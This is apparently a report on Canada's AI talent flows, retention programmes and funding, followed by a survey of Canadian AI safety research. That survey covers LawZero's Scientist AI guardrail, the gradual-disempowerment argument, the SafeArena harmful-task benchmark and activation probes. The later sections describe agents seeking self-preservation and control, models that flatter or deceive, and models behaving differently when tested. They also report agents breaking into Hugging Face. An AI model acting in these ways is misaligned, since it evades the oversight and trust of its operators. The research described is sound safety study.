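Pineau already lived in Canada when she left an American employer for a Canadian one in 2025, so it is easy to overstate the move as a return. She had left Ontario decades earlier for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then came back to a post at McGill. Her 2025 move gave a Canadian employer a very senior researcher but did not change the number of researchers working in Canada. Hugo Larochelle made a similar move the same year, leaving Google's Montreal group to become scientific director at Mila.

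Canadian companies outside the AI industry also hire from the technology giants. The AI units of TD Bank and the Royal Bank of Canada were recruiting in San Diego. TD has persuaded people to leave technology firms by offering them the chance to decide how a bank uses AI, for example in tools that help call-centre staff answer customers correctly. Researchers in both units still publish papers. Their main work is far from the frontier, but these jobs give researchers who want to live in Toronto an alternative to a university or a foreign-owned lab.

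Nick Frosst of Cohere thinks students' attitudes have changed too. He told Global News in *ChatGPT wouldn't exist without Canadian AI pioneers* (2023) that when he was at university "there was really a dream of California or bust", and that he believed the dream was fading as Canadian wages and opportunities improved. Frosst was hiring in Toronto at the time, so he had a strong incentive to say this. MacroPolo's small samples, which end a few months earlier, if anything suggest the opposite.

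The same article suggested that the United States might be gaining most from Canadian talent, with Hinton working mainly for Google and Sutskever at OpenAI. By the middle of 2024, Hinton had left Google and was based in Toronto, and Sutskever had left OpenAI and started another company abroad.

### Which moves are drain and which are circulation

"Brain drain" and "brain circulation" describe movement between countries as a whole, so a single career can only contribute to one or the other. It contributes to circulation if the person comes back or keeps doing a real share of their work in Canada, and to drain if they do neither.

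| Researcher | Foreign employer | Latest post | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google and OpenAI, 2013–2024 | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence | Drain |
| Guodong Zhang | xAI, 2023–2026 | Co-founder, Epochal | Drain so far |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google, OpenAI and Apple, 2014–2022 | Joined DeepMind in 2022 | Disputable, as he came from the US |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, part-time, 2013–2023 | Professor emeritus, Toronto | Circulation |
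| David Duvenaud | Anthropic, from 2023 | Professor, Toronto | Circulation |
| Roger Grosse | Anthropic | Kept his Toronto professorship | Circulation |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI, 2023–2026 | Professor, Toronto, in March 2026 | Circulation, if he resumes work there |
| Jacob Tsimerman | OpenAI, from 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Depends on whether he returns |
| Raquel Urtasun | Uber, in Toronto, from 2017 | Waabi and the University of Toronto | Neither, as she stayed |
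| Sanja Fidler | Nvidia, in Toronto, 2018–2026 | Veeda AI and the University of Toronto | Neither, as she stayed |
| Joelle Pineau | Meta, in Montreal, 2017–2025 | Chief AI officer, Cohere | Neither, as she stayed |

A professor's leave matters much less than a resignation. If a professor with 25 working years left takes on two doctoral students a year, a two-year leave means the university trains at most four fewer students, while a resignation means about 50 fewer. A professor on leave may also return with new experience, as Duvenaud did after building evaluations inside a frontier lab. The gap is smaller if the university replaces the professor who resigns, which is usually easier than replacing one who is on leave.

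Fidler's years at Nvidia are hard to classify because she left full-time academic work for an American company but stayed in Toronto. She presumably paid Canadian taxes, and she could go on teaching. But Nvidia decided what the laboratory worked on and owned much of what it produced, so Canada did lose some control over her research. Counting people like her as emigrants would exaggerate how many researchers Canada has lost and obscure the question of who owns their work.

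Goodfellow left California for his doctorate, spent several years in Montreal, where he did his most famous work, and then went home. His departure lowered Canada's retention rate just as much as Sutskever's did, but Sutskever had settled in Canada as a teenager, so losing him looks much more like losing one of the country's own researchers. Had Goodfellow stayed in California, Canada would never have had him. Canada seems to recruit foreign students partly in the hope that they will stay, so his leaving was still a disappointment, but the country lost nothing compared with never having admitted him.

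People with two employers are the hardest to count. Ba formally held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair while helping to run a company in California. Counting him would have overstated the number of chairs working in Canada, but leaving him out would have ignored the students he still supervised. A personal page hosted by the University of Toronto in 2024 lists one of those students as both a doctoral candidate there and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, with Ba, then at xAI, as one of two supervisors.

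## Why researchers leave, and what has kept or brought them

Jimmy Ba and Jacob Tsimerman were both professors in Toronto when American labs recruited them, so neither left for lack of a job. Researchers, founders and officials usually attribute such moves to higher pay, more compute, better investors, stronger colleagues or lower tax, and occasionally to the freedom to publish. Most of the evidence comes from people who stayed in Canada, people who hire, and organisations asking for money, with very little from researchers who left.

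### Pay and tax

Much higher American salaries draw skilled workers south, according to *Can Canada become the next Silicon Valley amid U.S. trade tensions* (Wahba, 2025). Wahba quotes Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto's business school, who says top talent is "really, really hard to keep here on a Canadian salary".

Saru Kanapathipillai, a startup founder and University of Waterloo graduate, says more than half of his class now works in the United States, usually for higher pay and lower taxes (Look, 2025, *The U.S. brain drain could be Canada's gain*). In the same article, a Waterloo spokesperson says more than 90 per cent of the university's graduates over the past decade stayed in Canada. Both may be right, since the university-wide figure includes many people whom American technology companies never tried to hire.

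The labs rarely publish their offers, so comparing pay requires assumptions. Suppose a mid-career professor in Toronto earns C$200,000, and a researcher at Cohere earns C$250,000 plus shares worth C$200,000 a year. Suppose also that a frontier lab in San Francisco offers US$400,000 in salary and US$400,000 in shares each year, or C$1.12 million in total at C$1.40 to the US dollar. The tax rates below are rough averages for a single person, include payroll contributions, and treat the shares as ordinary income.

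| | Professor, Toronto | Cohere researcher, Toronto | Frontier lab, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | C$200,000 | C$250,000 | C$560,000 |
| Shares per year | None | C$200,000 | C$560,000 |
| Tax | 36% | 45% | 45% |
| Left after tax | C$128,000 | C$248,000 | C$616,000 |

On these assumptions, the lab's offer would leave the professor with nearly five times as much money, and the Cohere researcher with two and a half times as much. The shares could end up worth far more than assumed, or nothing. If they were worthless, the lab's salary alone would still leave about C$330,000 after tax, more than two and a half times what the professor takes home now.

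Tax explains little of the gap between the professor's take-home pay and the lab researcher's. If the lab paid the same C$1.12 million in Toronto, the researcher would pay about 50 per cent of it in tax instead of 45 per cent, a difference of C$56,000 a year. That is about a ninth of the gap, and higher rent in San Francisco could easily offset most of that difference. Tax may matter more to founders, who can make most of their money from a single sale of shares. In June 2026 the government promised to explore ways to encourage founders to reinvest such gains in Canadian AI startups.

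The same figures help explain why professors go on leave. Even if rent cost C$40,000 a year more in San Francisco, a two-year leave would be worth about C$900,000 after tax, and the professor would have a job in Toronto to come back to.

Some people turn the money down. Elissa Strome of CIFAR says leading researchers still choose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the network of colleagues (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors ahead of strategy*). Strome runs the programme that pays for many of their posts, so she has reason to stress its attractions. It is also unclear how many of those professors ever had an offer from a frontier lab.

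### Compute and colleagues

*AI for All*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), lists advanced compute among the things other countries use to attract researchers. People interviewed for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said that access to compute helps the national AI institutes recruit.

The evaluation also describes delays in the C$40 million project to give AI researchers dedicated machines. The project should have been running by the spring of 2023, but parts of it slipped to as late as early 2025. Purchasing took longer than planned, equipment was scarce, and the organisations involved had trouble agreeing on how to share the chips. The delay covered most of the two years after ChatGPT came out, when researchers' demand for chips rose sharply.

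Sheila McIlraith, who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in Toronto, told CIFAR (2025) that its compute facilities had let her and her students study questions they otherwise could not have. That is good evidence that compute affects what researchers can do in Canada, but weaker evidence that a lack of it drives them out.

An older case suggests that computers alone may not be enough to keep researchers. Almost a dozen graduate students from a pioneering weather-modelling group in Tokyo emigrated to American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s. The group had worked with slow, borrowed computers for years, but the departures continued after Japan's weather agency got a modern one in 1959. In *The First Compute Arms Race*, Yang (2025) blames a shortage of research posts in Japan and generous American immigration rules.

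Colleagues seem to matter a lot to researchers who stay. In an ISED survey of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, 79 per cent named contact with the institutes as a benefit of the programme and 77 per cent named contact with other chairs. The only benefit named more often was the freedom to recruit researchers and students, at 85 per cent.

The same preference gives some researchers a reason to leave. A student who wants to study reinforcement learning with its founders has good reason to go to Edmonton, but one who wants to learn how to train the largest models will find few people in Canada who have done it. Funding more professorships would not easily fix this, because people learn this skill mainly by working at a frontier lab.

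### Jeremie Harris on investors

Jeremie Harris, a Canadian who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Parliament that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are in Silicon Valley, and have no Canadian equivalent, because the world's best investors are there. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he called this "the single most important factor by far" and said that regulation mattered only marginally.

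Harris was speaking partly from experience. He grew up in Canada, moved to California to build his startups, and kept them there after he came home. He said Canada had no equivalent to Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and coaches new startups, or to investors like Vinod Khosla.

Harris's examples only partly support him. DeepMind grew in London, and Google moved control of its AI work towards California long after buying the company. He also mentioned Shopify, an online-shopping company that started in Ottawa and raised much of its money in Silicon Valley. Shopify is good evidence that Canadian founders want Californian investors, but it also shows that a company can take their money without moving.

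Cohere is a similar case, because it has stayed in Toronto and a German investor led its latest funding round. But that round came only in October 2026, and Cohere's models are far behind the best. Trouble raising money outside Silicon Valley might explain the gap, but so might Cohere's choice, for years, to build small models for businesses.

The strongest counterexamples to Harris's argument are in China. Moonshot and DeepSeek are far from Silicon Valley, yet they have come closer to the American frontier than Cohere or France's Mistral. China has a huge home market and large technology companies, which Canada lacks. A frontier lab needs billions of dollars, but it can raise them outside Silicon Valley if the local economy is big enough or foreign investors are willing.

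Many foreign investors are willing to back Canadian companies. Bain, in a report written with Mila, says that American investors provide nearly 40 per cent of the venture capital invested in Canada and have backed two-thirds of its startups. The bigger problem is that the total amount of funding is small. Canadian AI startups received C$2 billion in 2024, less than 2 per cent of the world's AI venture capital, and people at Mila named funding as a main barrier to starting a company.

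Bain argues that investment should rise fivefold to match Canada's 10 per cent share of top AI researchers, but that share is out of date. It was 3 per cent in MacroPolo's data for 2022, and by that measure Canada's share of investment is only slightly low.

Harris's explanation also applies to founders more than to employees. Most researchers who leave Canada are taking a job, and investors affect them mainly by influencing where employers are located.

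### Freedom to publish

Freedom to publish better explains why people leave companies and governments than why they leave Canada. Hinton's resignation from Google is one example. Kevin Hall, a nutrition scientist, left the US National Institutes of Health in 2025 after accusing officials of censoring his research on ultraprocessed food, and the University of Ottawa has since hired him (Hines, 2026, *Nearly 50 researchers leaving US universities and heading to Canada*).

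An AI researcher who cares about publishing has a reason to prefer a university to a frontier lab, but that university could be Stanford as easily as Toronto. Canada gains an advantage only if researchers believe American universities have become less free, as some of the scholars who moved to Canada in 2026 do.

### What the remedies are for

Canada has several programmes for keeping or attracting researchers, and they address different causes.

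| Programme | Money | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | C$24 million for the latest 42 posts | Research funding, students and colleagues |
| Global Talent Stream | No sum given in AI for All | Slow work permits for people coming to Canada |
| Budget 2025 talent plan | C$1.7 billion | Research funding and equipment |
| Venture Scientist Fund | US$100 million target | Investors for new startups |
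| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500 million | Investors for growing companies |

None of these programmes is designed to match a frontier lab's pay, and the public compute described earlier is a separate effort.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are university professors who also belong to Mila, the Vector Institute or Amii. CIFAR gives them five years of renewable research funding and expects them to pursue new ideas and train students (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). With this money, they can change topic or hire another student without applying for a new grant. In 2023–24, 310 of their students graduated, nearly twice the government's target.

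In May 2026 CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of its budget for chairs to 42 professors, with 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. That is about C$114,000 per chair per year, and it helps pay for laboratories as well as professors. Even if all of it went to salary, the Toronto professor in the example above would earn C$314,000, well below the frontier lab's salary even before counting shares.

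Matching the lab's full offer for 200 professors would cost an extra C$184 million a year. The institutes requested C$186 million in total to extend the whole programme by several years, to 2036.

CIFAR and the three institutes made that request in July 2025, as part of a C$434 million proposal to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. They warned that Canada would be unable to recruit more AI researchers through the programme after 31 March 2026. In documents that The Canadian Press obtained, the institutes said the uncertainty was already affecting the next year's hiring, because professors look for jobs nine to twelve months ahead. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* that the proposal also cited Canadian universities' loss of professors to xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT.

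The government left the request out of its November 2025 budget. The date passed without the break the institutes had feared, because CIFAR still had the C$24 million to award in May. Strome said existing posts had funding until at least March 2027 and there was "no gap". She added that the programme would have been in trouble if the government had not been talking about a new strategy. The warning was therefore somewhat overstated, though the organisations that gave it were about to run out of money for new posts.

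AI for All, published two weeks after the May awards, promised to expand the programme from 130 chairs to nearly 200. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, puts the increase at roughly 70. But Hemmadi had counted 143 chairs in May, which would make the increase fewer than 60.

More chairs will not necessarily mean more frontier research. Three-quarters of the May awards went to people at Amii, which has been recruiting researchers who apply AI to other subjects. The new chairs include a biologist from Florida and a specialist in AI policy. The renewals included Sutton, David Duvenaud and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. Clune recently co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, so a professor evidently doesn't have to give up industry to hold a chair. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding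 round.

ISED's evaluation has the best evidence on whether the chairs affect where researchers work. Of the chairholders surveyed, 61 per cent had considered a research post abroad, and 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Those answers are consistent with the programme keeping people in Canada.

People who want their funding renewed could also be expected to give these answers. Considering a post abroad does not mean receiving an offer, and a survey of current chairholders misses most of the professors the programme failed to keep. A stronger test would compare the share of chairholders still in Canada after five years with the share among similar professors who narrowly missed a chair. ISED's evaluation relied on surveys, interviews, case studies and programme data, so it cannot show how many chairholders would have left without the programme.

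### Visas and American policy

Canadian employers use the Global Talent Stream to get work permits for skilled foreigners quickly. The AI for All strategy promises to expand the stream for AI workers and to adjust the rules on permanent residence so that more of them can stay. The stream could help Cohere replace a researcher who leaves for San Francisco, but it gives that researcher no new reason to stay. The strategy cites no evaluation of whether the stream has changed where people choose to work.

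In 2023 Canada offered work permits to people in the United States on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Applications reached the limit within two days, according to Bain. This shows demand for the permits but not how many people moved, because some applicants may only have wanted a fallback in case they lost their American jobs.

American policy has since given foreigners more reason to consider Canada. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration imposed a US$100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. The fee is an eighth of one year's package at the frontier lab in the pay example and would probably not stop that lab from hiring someone it badly wants, but it could exceed a new employee's annual salary at a university laboratory or small startup.

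The fee also does little to stop Canadian citizens from leaving, because a trade agreement lets Canadians in many professions work in the United States without an H-1B visa. An Iranian or Indian citizen who has just finished a doctorate in Toronto cannot use that route, so the fee is more likely to keep foreign graduates in Canada than Canadian ones.

Cuts to American science funding affect a different group. Look reports that the administration cut up to US$400 million from Columbia University and that Harvard and other universities froze hiring. A study by the journal *Nature* found that American scientists' applications for Canadian jobs rose 41 per cent in the first three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. But Canada has weakened its position by capping applications from international students. Gabriel Miller, the head of Universities Canada, told Look that the cap had damaged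 the country's reputation.

### The 64 scholars hired in August 2026

The government's main attempt to attract researchers is the C$1.7 billion talent plan in Budget 2025, which aims to bring more than 1,000 of them to Canada. The plan includes C$1 billion over 12 years for up to 100 senior research chairs, C$400 million for research facilities and C$120 million for early-career researchers (Government of Canada, 2026). It also funds doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. In May 2026 the government announced 659 of these awards for people from 72 countries, including Canadians returning from abroad.

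On 27 August 2026 the government named the first 64 senior chairs. Forty-eight of them came from American institutions, including Harvard, Yale and MIT, according to the New York Times figures in Slashdot's *Canada Hires 48 Scholars Away From Top US Universities* (2026). The 64 chairs will cost C$504 million over eight years, or about C$980,000 per chair per year. That is more than eight times the average for the latest Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

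Few of the 64 work mainly on AI. The list in University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* covers subjects from Arctic governance and maternal health to wildfires and RNA biology. Only five chairs have AI in their titles:

- designing and making new semiconductors
- studying nature and wildlife
- the physics of complex materials
- environmental monitoring
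- electron microscopy

A few others surely use AI without mentioning it, for example in protein design. But no title refers to AI safety or to building general-purpose models, so the programme adds very little to Canada's frontier AI research as defined earlier.

The 64 appointments are stronger evidence than the survey of AI chairs that a programme changed people's decisions, because these scholars had jobs in other countries and agreed to move. Several explained why. Katy Backes Kozhimannil, a public health researcher going to Calgary, called the long-term funding unlike anything she had seen. Chloé Arson, an engineer going to McGill, said that the United States had no large-scale funding for projects like hers and that the political climate there had influenced her.

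Their answers make it hard to separate the effect of Canadian money from that of American policy. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, for Europe or for a cheaper post in Canada. The government has published no evaluation that separates the two effects, and one would be premature because the new chairs begin their programmes in July 2027.

These hires may do little to offset Canada's losses to frontier labs, because American science cuts most affect researchers who depend on public grants. A climate scientist who loses a federal grant has few private employers to turn to, so a Canadian chair with eight years of funding is very attractive. A machine-learning professor in the same position can often find a better-paid job at a company in the same city. Look similarly argues that the American private sector can absorb many of the scientists who lose public funding.

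The new professors will train students, and some may work with AI researchers, but those who specialize in other fields, such as wildfires, do not replace a machine-learning professor who joins OpenAI.

### Money for companies

The Venture Scientist Fund and the Canadian Tech Growth Fund respond to the problem that Harris described. Mila and the Montreal investment firm Inovia Capital launched the first in January 2026 to help researchers turn their work into companies. They hope to raise US$100 million for at least 55 startups, or about US$1.8 million each. That could pay a small team for a year or two, but not for the compute needed to train a large model.

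Alex Shee, who helps run the Venture Scientist Fund, said little about its progress in a September interview for Soltys' *How Canada can keep its AI talent* (2026). The fund is too new for anyone to know whether the founders it backs would otherwise have gone to California.

The C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is for larger companies. AI for All says the fund will provide growth capital and sometimes take shares in promising AI firms, to help them keep their staff and patents in Canada. The fund's budget is less than a third of what the government has agreed to invest in Cohere.

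Solomon has defended such shareholdings as part of a wider strategy to stop leading AI companies from leaving the country (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The opposition Conservatives want the government to publish the terms of the Cohere deal and explain why it needed to invest at all (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The question is fair because private investors were putting in money too. The government was probably paying for the conditions attached to its shares, including the Canadian headquarters.

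Public money did not keep Element AI Canadian, but Cohere has far more customers than Element AI did, so it may well do better.

A well-funded company can also compete on pay, which the AI chairs cannot. Under the assumptions used earlier, Cohere could match the frontier lab's offer for 100 of its own researchers at an extra cost of C$67 million a year, about 1 per cent of the C$7 billion it hopes to raise.

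## AI safety research done in Canada

Making AI safer can require much less from a frontier lab than making it more capable. Only studies of a leading model's internals need the lab's private weights. Research that uses mathematics, small models or published evidence doesn't even require a paid account, and LawZero, almost certainly Canada's best-funded AI safety project, has mostly done this kind of research so far.

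### The idea behind Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain events without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan four months before LawZero opened. Twelve of the paper's 13 authors had posts at Mila.

Their argument starts by defining an agent as something with intelligence, a range of actions it can take, and goals that guide those actions. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is aware but cannot move, has intelligence without the ability to act. The frontier labs are building systems with all three.

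On this view, such systems could be dangerous even when their assigned goals are harmless. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains more control over its surroundings, so an agent trained to succeed may learn to seek both. Current training methods add to the problem, because a model that imitates human writing can pick up human drives, and one rewarded for pleasing people can learn to flatter or deceive them. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by answering questions.

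It could help scientists choose experiments or help researchers design safer AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), it will first serve as a guardrail, checking the actions that systems such as Claude and Gemini are about to take and blocking those that look too risky.

### How it would judge a proposed action

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that looks after a company's computers and proposes installing a software patch. The supplier has announced that the patch is safe. A model trained to imitate text might repeat this claim, but Scientist AI would record only that the supplier made it and treat the patch's safety as an open question.

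In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this step contextualisation. It turns nearly everything in the training data into a record of who claimed what, and when. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts.

The system then uses the evidence to estimate how likely it is that the answer to the open question is yes. Suppose 80 per cent of patches are safe, and suppliers describe 99 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. Out of 1,000 patches, suppliers would describe 792 safe ones and 120 unsafe ones as safe. The supplier's announcement therefore raises the probability that this patch is safe only from 80 to 87 per cent.

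Scientist AI would do this with a huge number of claims and possible explanations at once. The probabilities that result from weighing all the evidence this way are called the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can calculate them exactly for questions about the real world, so a neural network called the Predictor would learn to approximate them.

The Predictor can answer immediately or, for hard questions, use a slower method in which a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate claims, such as that the patch changes how the computers store passwords. The Predictor estimates the probability of each claim and uses these estimates in its answer. People can read the claims to see what the answer is based on.

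Ordinary program code around the Predictor makes the final decision. It compares *p*₁, the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, with *p*₀, the probability if the system holds back. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))

If installing the patch carries a 2 per cent risk of serious harm and waiting carries a 0.1 per cent risk, installing it makes the odds of harm about 20 times higher, a difference of about 3.0 in natural log-odds. If the limit on that difference is 1, the code would block the patch and could pass the decision to a person.

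Safety rules are often vague, and the 2025 paper also proposes a way to handle this. "Do not harm customers" might or might not cover a patch that locks some of them out for an hour. The guardrail would consider several plausible readings of the rule and block the action if it was too likely to break any of them. This is cautious, and an operator who found it too cautious would be tempted to raise the allowed probability of breaking a rule.

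### Why its designers expect it to be safer

The main reason is that training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. LawZero would train it on a fixed set of data. If people later observed the effects of its answers, those observations could go into the data for a future version, but only as ordinary evidence. Training would therefore not reward a Predictor for nudging events to match its forecasts.

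Scientist AI would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to carry out a long plan. Its training would favour short theories by halving a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. Bengio and colleagues point out that ten extra bits of hidden instructions would therefore make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence came in.

They also expect more compute to make the system safer, because it would bring the Predictor closer to the single correct answer to each question. They contrast this with experiments on existing models, in which larger models were more prone to deception.

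The 2026 paper turns part of this reasoning into a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing a particular serious harm, even behind its guardrail, is above a chosen limit:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

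Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and few Predictors would produce them by accident. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards the harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither provides values of *R* or *C* for a real system. The theorem shows what would have to be true for Scientist AI to be safe in this sense, but researchers still have to check whether it is true.

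The theorem also does not cover several dangers, including errors caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, and interactions between Predictors. Contextualisation, the first step of the process, does not yet have a finished method, and the paper only lists its requirements.

### LawZero's money, staff and results

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with C$40 million from philanthropic donors, which is consistent with the US$30 million reported in The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms in August 2025. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI, according to LawZero (2026).

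Government funding came later and was larger. Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, they together committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's announcement. Much of the press coverage left out the words "up to".

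BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, a new office in Berlin, and computing in Canada through two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Like Cohere, LawZero is expanding in both Canada and Germany. As of February, it planned to grow to more than 200 staff. The July 2026 paper has 16 authors, ten of whom worked at LawZero, and most of the others were at institutions in Europe.

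LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. The 2025 paper is a research plan without equations, and the 2026 paper is a partly formal argument that the plan could work. LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether Scientist AI would catch harmful actions that a cheaper monitor would miss.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A system that only answers questions may find few buyers, because companies want AI that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that much useful work doesn't need an agent. For example, Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to settle a question, for people to carry out. That is a reasonable answer for a laboratory, but not for a firm that wants AI to write its software overnight. LawZero seems to accept this limit, since its first product will supervise other companies' agents instead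 of competing with them.

A guardrail may be less capable than the system it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses results from cryptography and complexity theory to argue that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. The paper adds that if the Scientist AI were capable enough to do so, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent.

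In reply, the 2025 paper describes the guardrail only as a further line of defence and says that more research would have to establish whether it could guarantee safety. *AI Safety* similarly recommends surrounding it with independent checks. A guardrail that catches most dangerous actions would still be useful, but it could also encourage companies to deploy agents they would otherwise hold back.

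Compute is a more immediate problem. The 2025 paper says that calculating the probabilities exactly could take very large computing resources, and suggests two ways around this. The Predictor can approximate the probabilities and be more cautious when it is unsure, and in the short term LawZero can adapt existing language models into guardrails instead of training its own from scratch. The second option weakens the safety argument because those models learned by imitating people.

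Even if LawZero spent all C$300 million on renting chips, at the price used earlier it would get about 54 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of one frontier training run. It could build a useful guardrail with that, but it probably could not train a Scientist AI from scratch at the scale of the models it wants to supervise.

Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing it, by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out that action, and describing the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a combination of guardrails, tight security and law to address it. LawZero controls only the first two, and only for its own copy. If it published the weights, as many academic researchers would want, it would lose most of that control.

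Finally, the Predictor might have beliefs or aims that never appear in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues say their method reduces this risk, because the Predictor has to use the claims in its explanations and loses accuracy if they are false or inconsistent. They admit that the method would not reveal anything the network could not put into words.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments agreed to support it at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat, so Canada's main connection to it is Bengio.

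More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The writers work from published research, and a panel comments on their drafts. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate the panel's members. Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text, and they make no policy recommendations.

The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Some models could detect tests and behave differently during them, so tests before release might miss dangerous abilities. Several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing extreme risks, but most such measures were voluntary.

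The International AI Safety Report's influence on policy is hard to trace. Both full editions came out shortly before international AI summits and gave the delegates a common account of the evidence. But in February 2025, two weeks after the first full edition, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, even though Britain had commissioned the report.

Governments still disagreed widely about the risks of AI in September 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in the same week that the president of the European Commission invited the largest labs to talks on slowing frontier AI development. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

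### Research at the universities

David Krueger of the Université de Montréal and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) with four others. The paper argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

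The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to weaken laws, which would let them replace more people. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might become able to ignore its citizens, like one that lives off oil. The paper relies on argument rather than measurement, and critics can reply that voters would notice the trend and use AI to resist it. The paper warns that any company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors.

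If they are right, a guardrail like LawZero's Scientist AI would not be enough. Replacing one accountant with an AI system harms almost nobody, so Scientist AI would probably approve that replacement and the next million like it.

Other university work tests existing systems. In *SafeArena* (2025), Tur, Meade and colleagues, most of them at McGill and Mila, gave AI agents 250 harmful tasks, such as spreading false information or harassing someone, on four test websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 34.7 per cent of them. That model is now old, so its result is weak evidence about today's agents, but the tasks remain useful because anyone can run them on a new model.

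Krueger also co-authored *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly outside Canada. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers passing through a model's layers. The researchers trained probes to recognise conversations in which a wrong answer could do serious harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same conversations, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The study required access to a model's internals, which an open-weight model provided.

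### Grants

In April 2024 the federal government announced C$50 million for AI safety, along with C$350 million for AI adoption and C$2 billion for compute (Rutka, 2024, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*). The safety money led to the creation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November. The institute funds university research through a CIFAR-run programme.

Much of the AI safety research done in Canada addresses problems other than rogue AI. Of the teams that CIFAR selected in 2025, one works on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence and another on reducing AI systems' bias against people who speak a dialect.

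The institute also joined Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human oversight. The Government of Canada (2025) announced grants of up to C$1.8 million, access to more computing power than universities usually have, and private investment for researchers who want to start companies. At the price used earlier, the full grant could rent about 37 chips for a year, enough to study a large open-weight model in detail.

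Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. He also founded LawZero, which may receive six times as much public money as the whole 2024 safety budget, though Germany is providing part of that money. Canada has committed most of its safety funding to one scientist and one untested design. Bengio's record makes that easier to defend, but a setback at LawZero would leave the smaller grants as the main public funding for safety research.

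### Critics of the focus on extreme risk

Some of the best-known critics of this kind of research are Canadian. In 2023, Bengio asked Richard Sutton to sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and Sutton refused. He had read the main books on the subject and found their disaster scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he told Brownell (2023) in *Doom, Inc.*

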